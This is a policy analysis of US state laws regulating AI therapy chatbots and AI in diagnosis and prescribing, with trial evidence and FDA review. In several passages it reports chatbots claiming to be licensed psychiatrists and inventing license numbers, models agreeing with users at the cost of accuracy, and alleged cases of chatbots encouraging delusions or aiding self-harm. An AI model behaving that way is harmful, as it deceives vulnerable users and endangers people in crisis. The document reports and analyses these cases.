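False credentials are easier to prove, because an investigator can check a license number against the state's records in a few minutes. Pennsylvania, which is not on Ruder's list, sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed medical professionals. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when prompted.

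## State laws that allow therapy chatbots under conditions or restrict only their claims

Utah lets companies offer therapy chatbots without a licensed professional in the conversation if they tell users that the product is AI and protect what users write. New York requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of self-harm. Tennessee, California and Oregon restrict the titles and credentials that an AI product may claim. None of these five laws requires a clinician to supervise a conversation or approve a reply.

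### Utah's notices and limits on data

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, took effect in May 2025. It applies to generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like the confidential ones people have with a licensed therapist. It covers such a chatbot only if the supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The "reasonable person" test makes the law hard to avoid by relabeling a chatbot, because a "wellness companion" that takes users through a course for depression may still look like treatment. The law exempts software that only plays scripted content, such as guided meditations, or only matches users with human therapists.

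The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user first gets access, whenever the user asks, and at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for more than a week. A daily user who never asks might see the notice only once.

Suppliers may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, or share them with third parties. The law makes exceptions for health information that a user's doctor or health plan needs, and for contractors that help run the chatbot and follow federal privacy rules. These exceptions are badly drafted because they mention health information but not other messages. An app built on another company's model has to send that company everything the user types. Read literally, the law would bar the app from sending messages that contain no health information, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

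Advertisements inside a conversation must be clearly labeled and disclose any sponsor. The supplier may not use a user's messages to choose which product to advertise, so it can't promote a sleep supplement because the user mentioned insomnia. But it may use them to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, which seems to allow it to offer a paid upgrade when the user sounds most distressed.

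Utah's consumer protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also make a company give up money it earned by breaking the law, and can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of an order.

### Utah's defense for suppliers who file a safety policy

HB 452 addresses the quality of the chatbot's advice through an incentive rather than through its mandatory rules. A supplier that writes a safety policy, files it with the state and follows it gains a defense if the state accuses it of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct.

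The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot. The supplier must test the product before release and regularly afterward to ensure it "poses no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist. The supplier must have a way to respond in real time when someone is in immediate physical danger, and must put users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. Separate records must describe the underlying models and their training data. A small company could have difficulty providing these records if it rents its model from a developer that keeps the training data secret.

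Therapists influence the product before it reaches the public but do not decide what it tells a particular user. The state does not have to approve the policy, but a supplier that relies on the defense must prove that it complied. The adequacy of the tests may be the hardest thing to prove, because the law does not explain how to measure the risk of ordinary therapy.

The defense applies only to administrative and civil actions under Utah's licensing law. It would not stop a criminal prosecution, a consumer protection fine or an injured user's lawsuit.

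*U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes Utah as relying on users to protect themselves once they know they are talking to a machine. That is a fair description of the mandatory rules, but companies that choose to file a safety policy must do much more.

### New York's rule for companion chatbots

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis response for any "AI companion". AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a continuing human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A therapy chatbot could easily do all three, but one that waits for the user to raise every subject might fall outside the definition. So might a general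 assistant whose maker designed and marketed it mainly for research or efficiency.

The operator must make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The law does not require anyone to read the conversation, call the user or check whether the user contacted the hotline. It also sets no minimum detection rate, so it is unclear whether a simple keyword filter would comply. Such a filter might catch the word "suicide" but miss a user who writes that his family would be better off without him.

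Users must also see or hear a notice that they are not communicating with a human. It must appear when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

### Laws on titles and credentials

Under Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 2026, anyone who develops or deploys an AI system may not "advertise or represent to the public" that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. These professionals include psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers and several others, according to LexBlog (2026). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000, and private parties can sue under the state's consumer protection act. Idaho passed a similar law the same week, according to MultiState's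 *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

LexBlog reports that the sponsor, Senator Page Walley, wanted to make clear that only humans can act as qualified mental health professionals, but the text restricts only what companies claim. Senator Bo Watson worried that the words "develops or deploys" could expose AI developers to liability and stifle innovation. That risk looks small for a developer that doesn't claim its model can act as such a professional. It is less clear whether a chatbot has represented anything "to the public" if it privately tells one user that it is a psychologist.

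The California Legislature's *Health care professions* (AB 489, 2025) applies the state's existing bans on false professional titles to companies that use those titles in an AI product's "advertising or functionality". "Functionality" should cover the chatbot's own replies. The law also forbids wording that implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It covers every licensed health profession, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a single chatbot's replies could produce hundreds of violations in a short time.

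The Assembly passed the final version 79–0 and the Senate 39–0, according to LegiScan's *Health care professions* (2025). A California Assembly analysis listed no opposition, and the supporters included Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats patients. Health companies can accept a rule like this fairly easily because it does not restrict what their software does.

California left enforcement of AB 489 to the boards that license each profession. In its *Legislative Advisory*, the California Board of Psychology says it will use cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline. It describes the law as binding people and entities "regulated by the Board", although AB 489 applies to anyone who develops or deploys the AI. Boards can also ask a court for an injunction, which is probably more useful against a technology company that holds no license. The board that oversees counselors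 and family therapists was still working out its role a week before the law took effect in January 2026. In *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements*, Helms (2025) recommended that its members hold an open discussion.

Oregon's law protects nurses' titles. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that nurses had grown anxious after a company announced a $9-an-hour AI program for work that nurses are paid about ten times as much to do. Representative Travis Nelson, himself a nurse, proposed barring any "nonhuman" entity from using the title "nurse". In the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025), senators replaced that ban with a list of eight protected titles, including "registered nurse" and "certified nursing assistant", and their abbreviations. The word "nurse" alone is not on the list, so a company could arguably still sell an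 "AI nurse", the kind of product that prompted the bill. HB 2748 took effect in January 2026 and sets no penalty of its own.

### The same conversation under another label

White, who tested chatbots for the news outlet Spotlight PA, found a character on the site Talkie called "Dr. Jenna" that had more than 1,300 followers. When given a list of symptoms, the character suggested that depression could be the cause. A title law would allow the same suggestion, and any exercises that followed, if Talkie dropped the "Dr." and stopped the character from claiming a license.

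A title rule still prevents harm, because people may put off seeing a doctor if they believe that a psychiatrist has already assessed them. But a false credential does not always deceive the user. A character that White created on Replika at first declined to give advice and recommended a health care provider. It produced a false license number only after White told it that it was a doctor, and a user who does that already knows the credential is invented.

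In the same test, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. Title laws therefore probably have little effect on the best-known chatbots, regardless of how many people use them for emotional support.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania is seeking a similar result under its existing licensing law. On May 1, 2026, it sued Character Technologies, whose site Character.AI hosts more than 18 million user-created characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

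The investigator told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess his need for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It said it had a medical degree from Imperial College London and had practiced for seven years. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there and gave an invalid license number.

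Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practice medicine, purport to practice it or "hold forth" as authorized to do so. The state argues that the company broke this rule through its software. It does not have to show that anyone was injured. Its argument relies mainly on the title and the false license number, even though the offer of an assessment looks more like practicing medicine. WTOP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) says the case could raise the question of whether AI can practice medicine at all. A court could rule for the state on the false credentials without deciding that question.

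According to the law firm Dechert, the company says its characters are fictional and every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. It argues that people who know an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument is weaker here than it would be in a suit by a misled patient, because the state does not need to prove reliance. The company's stronger argument is that the characters are fictional, since an actor who plays a doctor on television is not practicing medicine. However, an actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms and offer to assess them.

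The company could also blame the user who created Emilie. That would help the company defend the profile, but its own model generated the license number.

The First Amendment is another possible defense. Character Technologies raised it in an earlier federal case over a teenager's suicide. The judge let the case continue and was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* by FIRE, a free speech group that considers the judge's analysis cursory.

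The state wants a court order to stop the conduct and has not asked for money in this suit. Lopopolo reported in July that the case had been delayed and that the company's response was due by September 1. Lopopolo argues that existing laws may be the fastest way to hold chatbot companies to account, and nearly every state could copy Pennsylvania's approach, but this case has not moved especially quickly. There appears to have been no ruling by early December, after seven months.

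Under a bill that the New York Senate passed in May 2026, chatbot operators could not avoid the bill's liability by telling people that they are talking to a machine, Dechert reports. The bill then went to the Assembly.

### One chatbot in Utah, Tennessee and California

Suppose a company advertises an app called Mira as "your AI psychologist". The app takes users through a ten-week course for depression and earns money from ads. The company then considers calling it a "wellness companion" instead, without changing the course.

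| State law | As an "AI psychologist" | As a "wellness companion" |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Must give AI notices and follow limits on data and advertising | Probably the same duties, since users would still expect treatment |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Unlawful to advertise | Lawful, with no further duties |
| California AB 489 | Probably unlawful in advertising and in Mira's replies | Lawful if Mira never claims or implies a license |

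Utah's law costs this company the most, because Mira loses its targeted advertising under either name. To get the defense against a charge of unlicensed practice, the company must also pay for therapists, testing and records. Users can keep using the app, and they get privacy protections that neither title law provides.

Tennessee's law requires little more of the company than new advertising. California's requires more engineering, because the company has to stop Mira from claiming a credential even when a user asks it to play a psychologist. The company can comply with both laws whether or not the course works. In both states, officials might still argue that the course itself is unlicensed practice, but they would have to rely on older law and prove more than a false title.

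The differences matter most if a user tells Mira that he plans to kill himself. Utah requires a crisis procedure only from suppliers that want the defense. Neither Tennessee's SB 1580 nor California's AB 489 requires one, but California has a separate companion chatbot law with requirements similar to New York's (Bacal, 2025, *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*). If Mira counts as a companion, the company must have a procedure for detecting suicide risk.

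## Evidence and arguments about keeping AI out of therapy

A ban on AI therapy protects people if the chatbots harm them or if they would otherwise see a therapist, but it hurts them if the chatbots work and they would otherwise get no treatment. Trials suggest that therapy chatbots can modestly relieve depression over a few weeks, at least in adults who are not in crisis. The evidence of serious harm comes mostly from general-purpose and companion chatbots, which most of the bans do not clearly cover.

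### Trials of therapy chatbots

Researchers usually report results as an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 66% of the comparison group.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 randomized trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots taught cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They reduced depression, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62), but had almost no effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots used prewritten replies, so the average effect is weak evidence about language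 models, which compose their own.

In a trial from April 2026, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a purpose-built therapy app called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no treatment. After three weeks, depression had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the untreated group (*d* = 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, though a trial this small could miss a moderate difference.

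The researchers relied on the two products' automatic safeguards and reported no safety incidents. But they excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the trial shows little about how either product handles severe illness.

It is also unclear whether a therapeutic design keeps people engaged. Only 17 of ChatMind's 44 users completed every session, compared with 38 of the 60 people assigned to ChatGPT. But *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot with 45 university students, found that they practiced mindfulness more regularly with a specialized chatbot than with a general one. The pilot did not establish any clinical benefit.

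Few trials compare a chatbot with human treatment. In one 12-week trial, distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform ended with lower anxiety than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). Group therapy is a stricter comparison than a waiting list, but the result does not show that the platform would match individual therapy.

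The London company Limbic has published two other comparisons. One of them, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), reports a six-week trial by the company's researchers. People engaged with Limbic's app 2.4 times as much as with digital workbooks, but the app was no more effective.

Limbic's second study, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested therapeutic skill. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an account by a medical device consultancy, reports that 227 volunteers each had one session with a human CBT therapist, a standard language model or the same kind of model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of CBT skill, against 3.2 for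 the models alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists. The scores measure how competent a single session appeared from its transcript, and a patient might not recover even after a highly rated session.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) reports Dartmouth's test of Therabot, the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks, and put the others on a waiting list. The effects were large, with a *d* of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression over eight weeks. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better.

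Studies without a comparison group are even less informative. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. Participants' depression fell within ten weeks (*d* = 0.93), though the researchers classed 57% of them as not responding. Some of this improvement may have happened without the chatbot, because people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. The study only compares the same people before and after, so its larger effect doesn't show that the chatbot works better than Therabot.

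### The staff behind the chatbot

Therabot's developer, Nicholas Jacobson, told a federal advisory committee that his team monitored every message in near real time, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Software flagged possible crises, and staff assessed the risk when needed. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a vendor's blog post that favors therapist-led products, says staff stepped in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct the chatbot when it tried to give medical advice.

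Those 28 interventions occurred among 106 users. At the same rate, an app with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions in a similar period, and staff would have to read all the messages to be sure of finding them. A commercial app without such staff may not be as safe as Therabot was in the trial.

Automatic crisis detection is a partial substitute. Innolitics reports that Limbic's risk detector had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of risky messages the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the detector would miss about 31% of risky messages. It would probably miss a smaller share of people in crisis, because each person may send several risky messages.

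### Chatbots and users in crisis

At the same committee meeting, the researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong presented evidence that general language models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm. Both had worked on a 2025 study led by Stanford researchers. In one test, a user wrote that he had lost his job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters, and some chatbots listed bridges. The models' answers also showed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression.

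Companies have since replaced many of the models in that study, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current products. One cause of the failures may be harder to remove. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee that language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. This tendency is a serious flaw in a therapist, who sometimes has to tell a client that a frightening belief isn't true.

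The most serious allegations against chatbots come from lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the case as a model and legislators to use it to identify problems to address. Eight more states sued in October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

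These complaints are allegations. Even if a court accepted them, they would show that a chatbot can contribute to a death, but not how often that happens or how many people chatbots have encouraged to get help. They also concern a general-purpose chatbot, which Nevada's ban probably does not cover.

### Where people would go instead

Opponents of bans argue that most people with a mental illness are not choosing between a chatbot and a therapist. About 23% of US adults have a mental illness, according to the head of the FDA's device center, cited in McKay (2025), *A New Mental Health Rx?* Research cited by Kuta and colleagues suggests that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waits average more than three months. Only 23% of people with depression in those countries receive minimally adequate treatment.

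Many people already use AI for mental health advice. In a survey that RAND researchers published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had done so, which would be roughly 5.4 million people.

After a ban, the people it is meant to protect could see a human therapist, use a general chatbot or get no help. No study appears to have measured which happened in Illinois or Nevada after 2025. Researchers could compare therapy visits, crisis calls and chatbot use in Illinois and neighboring states before and after August 2025, when Illinois users lost access to Ash.

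If a state bans AI therapy, human care is probably the least common alternative people turn to. Besides cost and waiting lists, people avoid treatment because they want to handle problems themselves, feel too busy or do not think they need it, as Kuta and colleagues note. A ban does not remove any of these reasons. One of the FDA's hypothetical cases involves a patient who had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software.

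General chatbots are an easier substitute. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

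If Kuta and colleagues are right that ChatGPT relieves mild depression about as well as a therapy app, the ban would do little harm to people who switch to ChatGPT, but it would not protect them much either.

The strongest reply to the access argument is that underserved people might get chatbots while others get human care, a concern the FDA's advisers raised. An insurer or a legislature could also treat a cheap app as a reason not to pay for more therapists. That risk is real but speculative, and requiring insurers to cover human therapy would address it more directly than banning the app.

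### What a license adds

Supporters of bans also argue that therapy involves more than good replies. A licensed therapist has to keep clients' information confidential, respond when someone is in danger and answer to a licensing board. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a California bill, written by State Senator Steve Padilla, that would bar AI from practicing psychotherapy but let it handle administrative work and support clinicians. California was not on Ruder's November list of states with bans.

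The argument about accountability is the most persuasive. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily told the FDA's committee that liability usually falls on the organizations that deploy AI, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice arrangements. Jacobson thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when their tool directly causes harm. A state could write that rule into law without banning AI from therapy.

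Legislators can impose the other duties on companies too, as Utah has partly done for privacy. A therapist's judgment about when to break confidentiality would be harder to reproduce. A therapist who believes a client is about to kill himself can call someone who knows him, while an app may have only an email address. Patricia Arean, a psychologist and former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested something closer to a license for software. Reviewers would examine the development team and transcripts or simulated sessions, then monitor the product after release.

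Requiring a licensed person to be in charge does not guarantee much supervision. When a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting the requirement with too few staff, the head of one AI company said regulations must require enough professionals for the number of users and hold them accountable if they cannot keep up. None of the state therapy bans sets a ratio of professionals to users.

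### Whether a ban restricts speech

Talk therapy consists of speech, so a law restricting it may have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a licensed counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating professional treatment. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the state 8–1 because the counselor only talked with clients and Colorado let her express some views on the subject but not others. It sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

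A chatbot company could draw several arguments from *Chiles*. A state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it therapy, a point the technology trade group NetChoice stressed in *SCOTUS to Colorado*. The court also doubted that states have a long tradition of regulating counselors, since the first counselor licensing bill passed only in 1976. It contrasted Colorado's ban with malpractice suits, which require proof that a client was injured. Illinois can fine a company without such proof.

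But the AI therapy bans, unlike Colorado's law, forbid unlicensed therapy regardless of the opinion the chatbot expresses, and the court said licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. Whether Illinois's ban applies still depends on a conversation's subject and purpose, so a court could apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The weak evidence of harm from purpose-built apps would then matter a great deal.

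The counselor in *Chiles* was a person with her own opinions. A company challenging a ban would have to argue that a language model's replies are the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them. The judge in the earlier Character Technologies case left open whether a model's output is speech at all, and *Chiles* did not involve software. If courts decide that it is not speech, the bans should be easy to defend.

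Nobody appears to have challenged an AI therapy law on First Amendment grounds yet. NetChoice has sued over a New York law requiring mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the law forces companies "to speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A NetChoice victory would be a greater threat to rules that make chatbots display notices than to bans. Laws against false credentials are safer, because the First Amendment gives little protection to fraud.

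### Federal review of therapy software

The FDA could evaluate AI therapy products instead of leaving states to ban them. It decides whether to regulate software mainly by looking at its intended use. In examples from FDA (2025), an app that gives daily motivational tips is not a medical device, while one that provides computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder needs FDA oversight. A company can therefore avoid review by calling its product a wellness app, even if users treat it as a therapist.

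By November 2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. It asked its advisers that month about several hypothetical therapy products:

| Product | Advisers' assessment | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription chatbot for adults with depression | Could widen access, but with substantial risks | Comparisons stronger than a waiting list; counts of missed safety events; clinician oversight at first |
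| The same chatbot without a prescription, for people with a diagnosis | Significantly riskier; mild cases only | Evidence as strong as for supervised use; long-term safety data |
| Chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Riskier still | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; extensive randomized trials |
| Chatbot that does this for several conditions | Riskiest | A very high standard of evidence and long-term research |
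| Prescription chatbot for children and adolescents | Much riskier than for adults | Large pediatric trials; continuous clinician oversight |

The agency has since let one such product reach patients without first authorizing it. Limbic's Unpacked offers people on Medicare 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone with an AI voice. It is part of TEMPO, a pilot in which companies collect evidence from real patients. MedTech Dive reports that the companies are exempt from the usual authorization while they do so. Clinicians supervise every patient and get immediate safety alerts. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders.

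Unpacked is close to what the FDA's advisers wanted as a first step, but it seems to be unlawful in Illinois, where even a supervised AI is not allowed to hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A depressed 70-year-old in Chicago could talk to ChatGPT every night but probably could not use a service in which a clinician watches for signs of danger.

The pilot has a weakness too. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He also warned that companies could use federal authorization to defend against patients' lawsuits.

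### Evidence for a ban, supervision or federal approval

A complete ban would be justified if therapy chatbots left users worse off than no treatment, or if banning them moved enough people into human care. Trials suggest that chatbots are better than no treatment for mild and moderate depression, at least over a few weeks, and nobody has shown that a ban would move enough people into human care. The case for a ban is stronger for children and for people who are suicidal or psychotic, because trials and pilots often exclude them and a single bad reply could be fatal. A state could limit its ban to those groups until there is better evidence.

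For other adults, the existing evidence best supports letting a chatbot treat people under a clinician's supervision. Rhode Island's law is closer to this than Illinois's. Researchers still need to compare the same chatbot with and without staff monitoring, while a second team watches both groups for emergencies. If the monitoring staff found dangers that the software missed, the state should require such staff and set a minimum number per user. If they found almost none in a trial of many thousands of people, supervision would be hard to justify for mild cases.

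Federal approval makes sense for a product that claims to treat depression without a therapist. The FDA should want trials lasting months that compare the product with individual therapy and with a free general-purpose chatbot. An expensive app that treats depression no better than ChatGPT might still deserve approval if it handles crises better, but the company would need to test that directly. States with bans could then exempt approved products, as Rhode Island already does.

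## AI in diagnosis, prescribing and messages to patients

States regulate AI less strictly in ordinary medical care than in therapy. Texas lets doctors use AI to diagnose patients if they review the records it creates. California lets clinics send patients AI-written messages that nobody has checked, as long as the messages carry a disclaimer. Utah has gone furthest, letting companies' software renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, issue new ones for acne.

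### What Texas doctors must review

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, is mostly about electronic health records. One section allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, if they stay within the scope of their licenses, no other law forbids the use, and they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell their patients that they use AI this way.

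As introduced, Texas's SB 1188 would have made practitioners review "all information obtained through the artificial intelligence process" for accuracy, but the Legislature narrowed this duty to records. Suppose an emergency doctor X-rays a patient with a broken hip, and the software finds no fracture. The doctor must review that finding if the software writes it into the patient's chart, but arguably has no duty under SB 1188 to check it if the software only displays it on a screen. Malpractice law covers some of these cases, because a doctor who carelessly trusts the software and sends the patient home can still face a lawsuit.

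SB 1188 does not specify when or how to tell patients about the use of AI. A broader AI law, HB 149, has required disclosure since January 2026. According to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, providers must clearly and conspicuously disclose AI use when they first provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies.

The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation of SB 1188 and $25,000 for a knowing one. Licensing agencies may discipline a practitioner only after three violations. The act sets no accuracy standard for diagnostic software. Its only content requirement for such software is that any tool built into a health record include the patient's biological sex.

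### California's choice between review and a disclaimer

California's AB 3030, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1120, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. The message must disclose that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, stays visible throughout an online chat, and is spoken at the beginning and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments, bills and other office business are exempt.

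A message also needs no disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. Review is therefore optional. A clinic that mainly wants to save its doctors' time can skip it and add the disclaimer, which takes almost no effort.

The law does not define how carefully the provider must read an AI draft. A doctor who skims 50 drafts could arguably send them all without a disclaimer, and patients couldn't tell them from messages the doctor wrote. A hurried review might be worse than none, since it removes the warning that would have prompted a patient to question a wrong dose. But a doctor who approves a message takes some responsibility for it, which a disclaimer does not achieve.

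### Other laws on clinical care

Most of the other recent laws also focus on informing patients. Utah's SB 226, from 2025, requires physicians and other licensed professionals to disclose their use of generative AI in "high-risk" interactions. According to the American Medical Association, these collect personal information, such as health details, and give advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a medical decision. From January 2027, an Arizona regulation will require behavioral health professionals to get informed consent before providing services that involve AI.

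Delaware's HB 191 became law in April 2026. Silverboard and colleagues report that it prohibits licensing any nonhuman entity as a physician, physician assistant or nurse, and bars such entities from using those professions' protected titles. No state has licensed software as a physician, so the law changes little for now, and it does not stop a licensed doctor from using AI. Delaware is also setting up a program for testing AI products, similar to Utah's. Such a program is compatible with the ban because Utah's doesn't give software a license.

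### How Utah waives its licensing rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, under which the state waives a rule for one company's product for a limited time to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. As with Utah's law on therapy chatbots, a company that follows a written safety plan gets relief from licensing rules.

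According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside clinicians review each medical proposal, and the agency that regulates the field must sign any agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months at first, and the office may extend it twice. The office can end it at any time, for any reason.

The first prescribing agreement went to Doctronic, a company that offers AI health advice and video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI authorize a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The state could otherwise treat this as unlicensed practice. The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce the rule against unlicensed practice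 for these renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, but the promise does not cover anything else the company does.

Doctronic's AI can renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the price at $4. The AI asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and must pass complicated cases to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

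The company argues that doctors already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. The argument is reasonable for a stable patient on an ordinary blood pressure drug. It is weaker for two drugs the state later removed from Doctronic's list. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, can be habit-forming.

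Utah has since approved other pilots. August AI and Legion Health also handle renewals, Expect Fitness provides physical therapy, and Dentacor's software helps diagnose dental problems from X-rays, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). For Legion, physicians check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and the next 1,000 afterward. The Utah Department of Commerce expects the physicians to agree with the AI more than 98% of the time in the first stage and more than 99% in the second.

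### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot began on October 5, 2026. The company says the pilot is the first in the country in which a state regulator has allowed AI to issue initial prescriptions. Adults in Utah pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

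Nolla's AI system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin (Accutane), a drug for severe acne that can cause birth defects. It must also block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said he hopes to lower the minimum age to 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

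Physicians check less of the AI's work at each stage, as described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | Share checked before the patient gets the prescription | Share checked afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 100%, by two physicians separately | Not needed |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | None | 100%, at least weekly |
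| 3 | All later patients | None | 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect or referral |

KSL describes the second stage as another 500 or so patients, which would extend full review to about the 600th.

The share of prescriptions that physicians check falls as more patients use the service. If 1,000 patients each get one prescription, physicians check 500 in the first two stages and about 50 of the rest, or 55% in total. If 10,000 patients each get one, physicians check about 1,450, or 14.5%. They check only 100 of those 10,000, or 1%, early enough to stop a mistake from reaching the patient.

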